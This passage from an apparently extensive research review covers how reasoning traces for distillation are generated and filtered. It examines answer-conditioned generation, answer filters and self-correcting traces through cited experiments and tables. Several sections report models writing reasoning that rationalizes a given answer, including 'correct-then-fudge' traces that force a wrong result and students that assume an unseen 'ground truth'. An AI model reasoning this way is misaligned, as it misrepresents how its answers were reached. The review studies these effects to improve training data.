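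The layout of a trace can make errors easier to find. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located the first error in their own wrong solutions more accurately when the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts than when it was free-form text. The advantage grew with model size. Dataset builders usually write the teacher's prompt, so they could ask for this layout.

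### Traces that correct themselves

Long traces often contain failed attempts. Suppose the teacher writes a fifth trace for 16/64, trace E. The teacher first strikes out the 6s and gets 1/4. It then tries the same rule on 12/24, gets 1/4 instead of 1/2, and rejects the rule. Finally, it divides both 16 and 64 by 16 and gets 1/4 again.

Yeadon and colleagues would count trace E as flawed. Their rules allow a trace to include an idea that is tested and abandoned, but they count a false claim as an error even if it is corrected later. Eight of their 24 flawed traces with right answers had errors of this kind. Counting those eight as sound would lower the share of right answers with flawed traces from 15.6% to 10.4%.

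Other researchers use different rules. Under the instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step is incorrect if later reasoning has to correct a fundamental flaw in it, even when the final answer is right. *OPV* (2025) is more lenient and accepts a whole solution if its conclusions are correct and at least one of its approaches is sound. Trace E would pass under this rule because of its final division by 16.

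*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels a step incorrect if it builds on an error (error propagation) and correct if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). In trace E, striking out the 6s would be labeled incorrect and the final division correct. A filter that requires every step to be correct would still discard the trace. To keep it, the builders would have to allow errors that the trace later rejects and doesn't rely on.

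Yang and colleagues tested three open verifiers on two sets of solutions that reached the right answer, one without errors and one with errors that were later corrected. The table shows how often each verifier judged the solutions correct.

| Verifier | No errors | Errors later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

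Yang and colleagues treat the rejections in the last column as mistakes, but under the rule in the physics study they would be correct detections. The same verdict therefore counts toward $f$ under one rule and $s$ under the other, so the two-filter formula is meaningful only after the builders decide whether they want self-correcting traces.

People also disagree about such traces. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently labeled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step was the first false one. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. In the main study, when physicists and a pair of language models both named a step, they chose the same one in 51.4% of traces.

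Long traces may also lack the information needed to judge an abandoned line of reasoning. *ARBOR* (2026) describes a system that flags failures in such traces, such as repeating earlier work or abandoning a line of reasoning. Four annotators confirmed 110 of the 176 flagged steps on which they reached a decision. In about an eighth of the cases that involved an abandoned line of reasoning, they couldn't judge that line from the text.

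Annotators also agree less on long agent runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the step that caused each failed run. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.674 on another with longer runs and more code. The lower figure excludes runs where no two annotators chose the same step, so agreement on the full set was lower.

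## Does it matter whether the teacher saw the answer before it reasoned?

In answer-blind generation, the teacher sees only the problem. Many pipelines instead use answer-conditioned generation, in which the teacher also sees the reference answer and writes reasoning that reaches it, so that the training set keeps problems the teacher can't solve.

Showing the model the answer before it reasons goes back to STaR, where Zelikman and colleagues called it rationalization. They used it only on questions their model had got wrong, and then removed the answer from the training example, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. Without rationalization, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 3.7 points lower. On GSM8K, where the problems added this way made up only 0.5% of the training questions, it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. The researchers also tried sampling with more randomness instead,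 but that produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

In theory, showing the answer could be harmless. Let $r$ be the reasoning in a trace. Answer-blind generation followed by an answer filter draws $r$ with probability

$$p(r\mid x,\ \text{answer}=a^*)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\;p(a^*\mid x,r)}{p(a^*\mid x)}.$$

A model that sees the answer before it reasons need not draw from this distribution, because a prompt that contains the answer calls for text closer to an explanation of a known result than to a search for an unknown one. If the model did draw from exactly this distribution, it would write the same traces that the filter keeps, with no failed attempts to discard.

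Showing the teacher the answer also weakens the filter. In the earlier formula for the flawed share of kept traces, $g$ is the probability that a flawed trace gives the reference answer. When the teacher has seen the answer, $g$ is close to 1, so the filter removes almost no flawed traces. Suppose a teacher that simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits is given 12/24. Without the answer, it strikes out the 2s and gets 1/4, and the filter discards the trace. If it has seen that the answer is 1/2, it may make the same mistake but add that 1/4 "simplifies to 1/2", and the trace passes.

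### Changing only the prompt

Lee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how much answer-conditioning harms the trained model. For each problem, Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated two traces without the answer and two from a prompt that gave the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept the first correct trace of each kind and used only the 935 mathematics problems that had both. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each set of traces. The training prompts for both copies left out the reference answers.

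The table gives each student's accuracy, averaged over three training runs and rounded separately from the gap. The last two tests are multiple-choice.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science and engineering | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
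| MMLU, general knowledge | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before fine-tuning, so training on the answer-blind traces left its score unchanged and training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it. The gap between the two fine-tuned models was zero on the easiest of the five MATH difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest.

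Neither difference on the multiple-choice tests is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, in which a model selects an option rather than deriving an answer. This explanation fits MMLU better than GPQA, whose physics and chemistry questions often take several steps to solve.

The answer-conditioned traces were also about 5,800 characters shorter than the answer-blind ones, which might have explained the damage. To test this, the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500, so length was not the cause.

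### Stating the answer first

A teacher that knows the answer tends to state it early. Let $\mathrm{pos}(y)$ be the point at which trace $y$ first mentions the reference answer, as a fraction of the length of its reasoning. For a set of traces $D$, Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate as

$$\mathrm{AFR}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{y\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathrm{pos}(y)<0.2\bigr],$$

which is the share of traces that mention the answer in the first fifth of their reasoning. The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% for the answer-blind ones. The second figure is well above zero, presumably because some problems are quick to solve and some answers are small numbers that come up anyway.

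The harm from an early answer may come from the training loss, which pushes the student to give the answer high probability before anything in the text supports it. The teacher could copy the answer from its prompt, but the student's prompt doesn't contain it, so the student may learn to guess an answer and then write reasoning to support it.

The students' own traces fit this account. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the answer-conditioned student stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Some of this gap arises because the answer-conditioned student writes longer traces, so the first fifth covers more text. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and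 4.4 points. Early answers were also more common in this student's wrong traces (74.2%) than in its correct ones (44.7%).

The answer-conditioned student also wrote longer traces, despite having trained on shorter ones. It gave no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems where both students gave an answer, the answer-conditioned student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

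To find out which traces lowered the student's score, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth of the trace and 497 that did not. A student trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2 on MATH-500, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2. Students trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

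The researchers then deleted the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early-answer traces. This line was typically about 300 characters long, or 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost (83%). The early statement itself seems to do most of the harm, because the teacher also had the answer while writing the rest of the trace, and deleting one line would hardly have helped if that had spoiled every step.

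### Seeing the answer and arguing for it

The original prompt gave the teacher the answer and an instruction to work toward it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer and changing the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Student's MATH-500 score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
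| Neutral, "final-check" version | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral, "out-of-band" version | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the teacher to work toward the answer rather than from showing it the answer. The two smallest losses may be slightly too low, because the researchers trained those students with a memory-saving software change. One answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2, and measured against that score the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points.

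### Other models and tasks

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, and found that the damage varied greatly between models. The answer-conditioned version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 29.8 points below the answer-blind one, while the gap for a DeepSeek model based on Llama was only 1.2 points. The best predictor of the gap was how much a model's answer-first rate rose when it saw the answer, with a correlation of 0.96 across all eight models.

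Measuring this rise requires only some sample traces, so builders could use the measurement to screen a teacher before training any students. For one NVIDIA model, the researchers predicted a gap of 17.4 points before training and observed 17.6. But eight models is a small sample, and the researchers left out a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored below 5%.

Answer-conditioned traces can still improve a model that has room to learn. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6 at first, 82.4 after training on its answer-conditioned traces and 89.7 after training on its answer-blind ones.

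In all these runs, the model trained on its own traces. When models from two other families wrote the traces for Qwen3-8B, the gaps were 14.8 and 10.2 points. The arrangement closest to ordinary distillation, in which Qwen3-8B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, gave the least certain result. The gap averaged 6.9 points, but the three runs gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and every kept trace passed the tests, the gap was 9.5 points on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests.

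The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and many of the results outside the main experiment come from a single training run. The main student already scored near the maximum on MATH-500, so the 16.2 points measure how much a strong model can lose rather than how much a weak one fails to learn.

A separate experiment found an even larger loss. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct traces the model had written unaided, and another on 800 it had written when given a full worked solution. The first copy scored 90.9 on MATH-500 and 51.0 on the 2024 AIME, while the second scored 65.5 and 20.2.

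The researchers attribute the loss to missing expressions of doubt. In a sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appeared about 182 times per unaided trace but only 9 times per trace written with the solution in view. A student that never learns to write "wait" may pass over mistakes it would otherwise catch. But the training traces written with the solution in view averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for the unaided ones, and the researchers did not control for length. Lee and colleagues used the same model and found a gap of only 7.3 points when they gave it only the answer. Seeing a whole solution may be worse than seeing only the answer, but the shorter traces could also explain part of the difference.

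### Diagnoses from a "ground truth" the student never saw

*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) is a more visible example of the same habit, from medicine. Its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, named the right disease in only 15.5% of test cases, so an answer filter would have discarded most of the traces it wrote without seeing the answer. The researchers therefore showed it the diagnosis for each of 18,388 training cases and told it not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end.

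The teacher often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy" in its reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on these traces picked up the phrase. It referred to a "ground truth" in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, even though its prompt contained no diagnosis, and in 89.1% of those cases it named the wrong disease. It then gave that wrong disease as its final diagnosis about three quarters of the time.

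Singh and colleagues removed these sentences with a text-matching rule and trained a second student on what remained. This student used the phrase in only 3 of the 2,000 cases, and its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student. Only the second student was significantly more accurate than the teacher.

The gain of 2.4 points comes to about 47 cases. The second student got about 48 more cases right where the first had named a wrong "ground truth", about 20 fewer where the first had named a correct one, and about 19 more among the rest. Singh and colleagues suggest that the phrase sometimes helped, since a rule that deletes it everywhere also affects cases where the student would have guessed correctly. But they warn against attributing the 20 lost cases to filtering. Cases with a correct phrase tend to be easy ones that the first student got right, and any other student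 would probably do worse on cases selected this way.

The rule also catches only one family of phrases, so a student could still assume the diagnosis in other words. Each student was trained only once, and none learned from traces written without seeing the diagnosis, so the experiment measures the benefit of removing those phrases but not the full harm of showing the teacher the diagnosis.

### Reasoning toward a wrong answer

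Showing the teacher the reference answer makes errors in that answer more dangerous, because the teacher may argue for a wrong answer it has seen. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a randomly chosen wrong answer in the teacher's prompt. The teacher gave that answer on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions, compared with the 13% to 14% expected by chance.

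In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write reasoning that led to a given wrong answer, because they wanted realistic examples of schoolchildren's mistakes for testing tutoring software. Some of the traces reached or approached the right answer and then added an unjustified step to force the required one. They call these correct-then-fudge traces.

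In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The trace correctly solves $x-3+5=12$ to get $x=10$. The required wrong answer was 4, so the trace then includes the claim that because she used 3 of her original spoons, "the package size was $10-6=4$", although the number 6 appears nowhere in the problem.

Ikram and colleagues told the model writing the traces to commit to one mistake from the start, never backtrack, and say so if no plausible mistake led to the given answer. A judge model still gave the lowest realism score to 23.8% of 26,584 traces. That score was reserved for traces that reasoned correctly and then fudged the work to reach the given answer, and for traces with broken arithmetic or logic, so the share of the first kind is unknown.

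Some fudged traces also survived the filters. In one, a driver has 90 miles left and one hour to cover them. The trace correctly calculates a speed of 90 miles per hour, then changes this to 60 because he "already drove at 60 mph".

Ikram and colleagues used a second filter that hid the end of each trace and had another model continue the reasoning. Only 42.9% of the traces led it to the required wrong answer. The same test could help reveal distillation traces whose reasoning doesn't lead to the final answer, but a strong model might hide the problem by solving the question correctly regardless of the trace. When Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 flawed student reasoning to continue, it reached the correct answer about 70% of the time despite instructions to preserve the mistakes.

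### When showing the answer may still pay

All 935 problems in the main experiment had correct answer-blind traces, so the teacher did not need to see the answers to solve them. STaR introduced the step of showing the model the answer for problems it had failed, and Lee and colleagues tested that case too. They trained one student only on answer-blind traces and another on the same traces plus answer-conditioned ones for the failed problems. The additions lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 92.2 to 90.7. Any benefit from covering more problems was smaller than the harm from training on answer-conditioned traces.

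The same step helped Zelikman and colleagues, but their model was much weaker, and the larger of their gains on the two question sets was on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no harm.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, defend answer-conditioning for reinforcement learning on problems that a model never solves, which leave no correct attempts to reward. They argue that a model learns more easily from its own explanation of a known answer than from an expert's solution, because its own explanation is closer to what it would normally write. On the hardest MATH problems, their method did better than training on expert solutions. This result does not conflict with the experiment on the 935 problems, because correct answer-blind traces are not available here. Some gains from showing solutions may have little to do with the answer, since *Privileged Solutions or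 Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that a related method works even when the teacher sees a solution to a different problem.

A teacher can also learn to avoid steps that make sense only to someone who knows the solution. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher each problem with its solution and trained it to write explanations with the reward

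$$R=r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda\,r^{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is high if a student model assigns high probability to the solution given the explanation. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is high if the explanation contains steps that are likely under the teacher given the solution but unlikely under the student without it. An unsupported early answer would therefore tend to lower the reward.

Students trained on this teacher's explanations averaged 49.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for students trained on cleaned-up traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 for the same 17,000 problems. Both the teacher and the prompt differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the solution. But it suggests that a teacher can see the solution and still write useful traces.

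### Remedies and their measured value

If the teacher can solve enough problems unaided, answer-blind generation with the usual answer filter is the safest choice. It avoided the whole 16.2-point loss in the main experiment, but it leaves out problems the teacher can't solve.

If a pipeline has to show the teacher the answer, the prompt can include an instruction to derive the result first. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, this lowered the answer-first rate from 47.4% to 36.0% and recovered about 12 of the 16 points while keeping every problem. The neutral instructions recovered even more. But a teacher may not follow this instruction, as the rare-disease traces show, so it makes sense to measure the answer-first rate again after changing the prompt.

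Builders who already have answer-conditioned traces can drop those where the answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning. Students trained on the remaining traces averaged 85.1 on MATH-500 over three runs, about 6 points more than students trained on the full answer-conditioned set, even though they had only about half as many examples. They still scored about 10 points lower than students trained on answer-blind traces.

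## Do students learn more from filtered traces than from unfiltered ones?

Dropping traces that state the answer early helps students, but the effect of dropping traces with wrong answers is much less certain. Five experiments compared students trained with and without a wrong-answer filter. None showed a clear gain from the filter, and several students did worse with it.

### Five comparisons

The most thorough of these experiments comes from the project that produced OpenThoughts3, the dataset that omits answer verification. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions to mathematics questions. They tried several filters, including one in which a GPT model verified the answers. For each filter, they trained a student on 31,600 of the traces it kept.

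*NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used science questions that a language model wrote from web documents. A judge model compared the teacher's responses with reference answers drawn from the same documents. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 follow a small bank of standard solution outlines. The training data normally included GPT-5.1's wrong answers, but some students trained without them. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a reasoning model on its own traces, shortened whenever a simpler model could solve the problem with little or none of the reasoning.

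The table gives the students' scores in percent. AQUA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HMMT is a high-school mathematics competition.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Traces before and after filtering | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 63,200; 31,600 | Average of eight benchmarks | 41.9 | 40.0 |
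| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 12,349; 7,646 | GPQA-Diamond | 31.82 | 32.15 |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | MMLU-Pro | 49.92 | 50.06 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000; 8,827 | AQUA | 67.52 | 65.75 |
| Same | Same | Qwen3-1.7B | Same | AQUA | 74.76 | 74.25 |
| Same | Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000; 7,482 | MATH | 48.76 | 48.84 |
| Same | Same | Qwen3-1.7B | Same | MATH | 59.72 | 60.42 |
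| Fan and colleagues | The student itself | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1,000; 421 | AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | HMMT 2025 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

The fifth experiment has no row because *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives no scores for it. The teachers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and the students were models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The only reported result is that students trained on unfiltered data did better than students trained on traces with correct answers.

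### Unequal amounts of data

Filtering usually leaves a smaller training set, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes two effects. Suppose that each right-answer trace adds $u_R$ to the student's score on average and each wrong-answer trace adds $u_W$. Real gains shrink as a dataset grows, but the signs are still informative. If the builders discard $m$ wrong-answer traces, the score changes by

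$$-m\,u_W \ \text{ without replacement,}\qquad m\,(u_R-u_W)\ \text{ with right-answer replacements.}$$

Discarding the traces without replacing them helps the student only if they do harm ($u_W < 0$), but replacing them helps whenever the replacements are more useful, even if the original traces teach the student something.

Guha and colleagues separated the effect of verification from the effect of data size by also training a student on 31,600 traces chosen at random. This student averaged 41.6, only 0.3 points below the student trained on all 63,200 traces, so the amount of data mattered little. The student trained on 31,600 verified traces averaged 40.0, so verification lowered the average by 1.6 points at equal size. It lowered the mathematics score from 64.8 to 61.4 but raised the science score from 46.7 to 48.3.

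For code, the best filter was a classifier trained to tell R1's answers from a weaker model's, and for science it was a rule that kept the longest answers. Neither checked whether answers were correct. Even these did only about as well as keeping everything, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

Fan and colleagues had no random set of 421 traces for comparison, so their experiment can't separate the effect of removing wrong-answer traces from the effect of removing more than half the data. The two smaller comparisons in the table have the same problem, although losing data evidently did little harm in those cases.

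### Small tests and few training runs

Most of the differences in the table are also too small to measure reliably with tests of this size. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 problems each, so the gaps that Fan and colleagues found amount to two and six problems. Every score in that experiment is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt per problem. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error of such a score is about 9 percentage points.

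The main results in *Hint Tuning* show how unstable these scores are. What appears to be the same model, trained in the same way, scored 53.3 on HMMT in the filtering experiment but 32.7 in the main results, where the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem. That difference is as large as the loss attributed to filtering. On AIME 2025, the model had scored 73.3 before training, so the comparison on that test shows only which training set lowered the score less.

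In the *NaturalReasoning* experiment, the gain on GPQA-Diamond is just as small, at 0.33 points. The test has 198 questions, and *NaturalReasoning* averaged the scores of three saved versions of each student, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 594. The student scored 31.82 both before any training and after training on the unfiltered set. If training on the traces barely improved the skills that the test measures, filtering them could hardly make a difference.

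Yang and colleagues trained each student ten times with the same random seed, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in GPU calculations. When they trained the Llama student on filtered traces with ten new seeds, its AQUA score rose from 65.75 to 68.35. This 2.6-point rise is larger than the 1.8 points the student had lost from filtering, and they report no unfiltered scores for the new seeds.

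Their gain of 0.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH is better supported, because the test has 5,000 questions and the repeated runs varied by only about 0.4 points, but it still depends on one seed. Some of the 2,518 discarded traces may also have contained sound solutions in the wrong format, because the published prompts require the teacher to answer with a number, while some MATH problems ask for an expression or an interval.

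### Wrong answers with mostly valid steps

A trace with a wrong answer might be worth keeping because it can still show the student a sound method. Trace C, for example, contains one miscalculation, but its method for simplifying 16/64 is sound.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) inspected ten wrong-answer traces each from Gemma-2-27B and a Qwen model, and found only minor problems in six of Gemma's and seven of Qwen's. They also inspected ten right-answer traces from each model, and judged four of Gemma's and two of Qwen's to be fundamentally flawed. Forty traces are too few to establish how common these cases are, but they show that the final answer can be a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

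*Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) gives related evidence by estimating how likely a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model would have been to answer correctly if it had stopped at various points in a trace. Even in traces with wrong answers, the estimated probability of a correct answer was high at many stopping points. Like other Monte Carlo estimates, these don't show that the steps before the stopping point were valid.

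To measure how useful such traces are for training, Chandra and colleagues trained students on sets generated by Gemma-2-27B that contained either only wrong answers or only right ones. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, the student they tested most fully, along with its score after training on human-written solutions.

| Task | Traces in each set | Human solutions | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
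|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 594 | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP | 354 | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | 7,131 | None available | 16% | 36% |

On GSM8K, the wrong-answer traces were as useful as the right-answer ones, but the two sets covered different problems. The wrong-answer traces came from problems that the teacher had failed at least once in 64 attempts, while the researchers drew the right-answer traces at random from a much larger set. The wrong-answer problems were therefore probably harder, which may have made up for the errors. Each score is also the student's highest on the test at any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable.

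Countdown gives the opposite result. The task is to combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and right-answer traces more than doubled the student's accuracy. Two other students also did better with right-answer traces, scoring 38% rather than 21% and 34% rather than 18%. The difficulty lies in choosing the operations, so valid arithmetic is not enough. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, the arithmetic in a trace that ends with 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 is correct, but the trace doesn't show how to reach 26, which takes 3 × 7 + 5.

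Yu and colleagues tested the importance of valid steps more directly. They started with correct-answer traces and added wrong-answer ones. Adding traces with many valid steps raised the GSM8K accuracy of four students by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while adding traces with few valid steps lowered it for all four. They don't say how many traces each set contained, so extra data may account for part of the gain, but it doesn't explain the loss.

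To use this result, builders need to identify which wrong-answer traces have mostly valid steps. They could do this with a step verifier, but not with an answer filter. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work in formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step, that extracted valid sub-proofs from failed proofs and trained on them.

### The loss of hard problems

Filtering by answer also changes which problems remain. Suppose a dataset has 500 easy problems, which the teacher solves 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. With one attempt at each, the filter keeps 450 easy traces and 50 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to 10%.

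With more attempts, most of the hard problems stay in the training set. If the teacher makes 16 attempts at each problem and the builders keep one correct trace per problem, a hard problem has a probability of $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%, of being kept. Hard problems then make up 45% of the training set. This requires more sampling and, by the earlier calculation of the flawed share, lets in more traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

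Guha and colleagues found some evidence that students learn more from hard problems. Before generating traces, they selected questions that a language model had rated as difficult or had answered at length. The best selection rule improved average scores by 4% for mathematics data and 6% for code, compared with choosing questions at random. Applying an answer filter afterward shifts the selection back toward easier questions, which may explain why verification lowered their mathematics score.

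The filter also tends to remove long traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that correct traces by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss on mathematics problems are shorter on average than incorrect ones. Fan and colleagues argue that long traces contain the exploration a student needs for hard problems. They report that filtering cut the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. However, the caption of the graph they cite describes the comparison set as DeepSeek traces, not as filtered ones, and their training limit of 32,768 tokens would have cut off the longest traces anyway.

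Length is also an imperfect sign of useful exploration. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that among traces for the same AIME problem, accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. The long traces that a filter removes include both useful exploration of hard problems and unproductive reasoning.

### Closeness to the student

Chandra and colleagues propose another reason wrong-answer traces can be useful: their wording resembles what the student would write itself. They measure this resemblance by the student's average loss per token at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH problems, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on the teacher's right-answer traces and 0.58 on its wrong-answer traces. The student scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 23% after training on the right-answer traces and 19% after training on the wrong-answer ones.

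To test the idea, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. The 9B model's score was better than with either kind of teacher trace. But paraphrasing barely changed the closeness measure, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), which fell from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may have helped because they were clearer or more consistent.

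Closeness can't replace correctness either, since traces deliberately written to be thoroughly invalid had a starting loss of 0.59 and left the student at 8%. Right-answer and wrong-answer traces were almost equally close to the student, so closeness also can't explain the difference between filtered and unfiltered data from one teacher. It is more relevant to the choice of teacher.

The choice of teacher can matter more than the filter. When Guha and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher for mathematics, the student's average rose from 41.6 to 44.2, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on several of the benchmarks. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus as the teacher, the student scored only 30.6.

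Those traces had not passed an answer filter, so the teachers may have differed in accuracy. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, removed that difference by having three teachers answer the same queries and keeping only verified responses. The students still differed in performance, and the one trained on AM-Thinking-v1's traces did best. An answer filter gives all these traces the same label, although they differ in length, wording and method.

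### Training against the rejected traces

So far the choice has been to imitate a wrong-answer trace or discard it. A student can also train to make such a trace less likely. In reinforcement distillation (REDI), which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, the student first trains on correct traces in the usual way. In a second stage it trains on pairs, each with a correct trace $y^+$ and an incorrect trace $y^-$ for the same problem, using the loss

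$$L=-\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\frac{\alpha}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a trace. Lowering this loss makes the correct trace more likely and the incorrect one less likely. The second term can fall without limit as the incorrect trace becomes less probable, so it could dominate training and damage the student's general ability to write. A weight $\alpha$ below 1 reduces this risk. REDI did better on mathematics than fine-tuning on the correct traces alone.

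Traces A and C show how a pair can isolate an error. Both use the method of dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, so training raises the probability of that step in A and lowers it in C, and the two effects partly cancel. The largest remaining difference is at 64 ÷ 16, which only A computes correctly. If C appeared without A, the same training would discourage a sound method.

The labels still come from the answer check. Trace B passes that check, so training makes the student more likely to produce it. If B is paired with C, the student learns to favor B, which uses an invalid method, over C, which uses a valid method but contains an arithmetic slip.

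Other methods use rejected traces without pushing their probability down. Yu and colleagues describe GLOW, which trains on correct and incorrect traces together and weights each trace based on how much its loss falls between successive passes over the data. They report that adding incorrect traces improved results on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, compared with training on correct traces alone. Rejected traces can also provide examples of errors for training a verifier, which then helps choose among a model's answers.

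### A higher average and a lost skill

The largest gain from filtering comes from an experiment whose average is misleading. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, trained a very small student, with 64 million parameters, on questions about restaurants. For some questions, the student had to decide whether review excerpts supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information. For others, it had to make a recommendation, or abstain if the evidence was inadequate.

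Three teachers each responded to 4,330 training questions. Only 353 of these questions had human labels, so Feng used them to train a gate, a statistical model that uses signs such as agreement among the teachers and their stated confidence to estimate the probability that a teacher's decision is correct. The gate kept 8,578 of the 12,990 responses. The weighted student trained on these responses in proportion to the gate's estimates, while the hard-filter student trained with equal weight on all the kept responses for a question.

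Over three training runs, the weighted student averaged 63.4% on 267 test questions, compared with 46.8% for a student trained on all responses. The table shows how often each student made the right decision.

| Right decision | Test questions | Unfiltered student | Weighted student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 44 | 78.8% | 3.0% |
| Refuted | 34 | 0% | 0% |
| Not enough information | 89 | 64.4% | 95.5% |
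| Answer | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstain | 67 | 0% | 74.6% |

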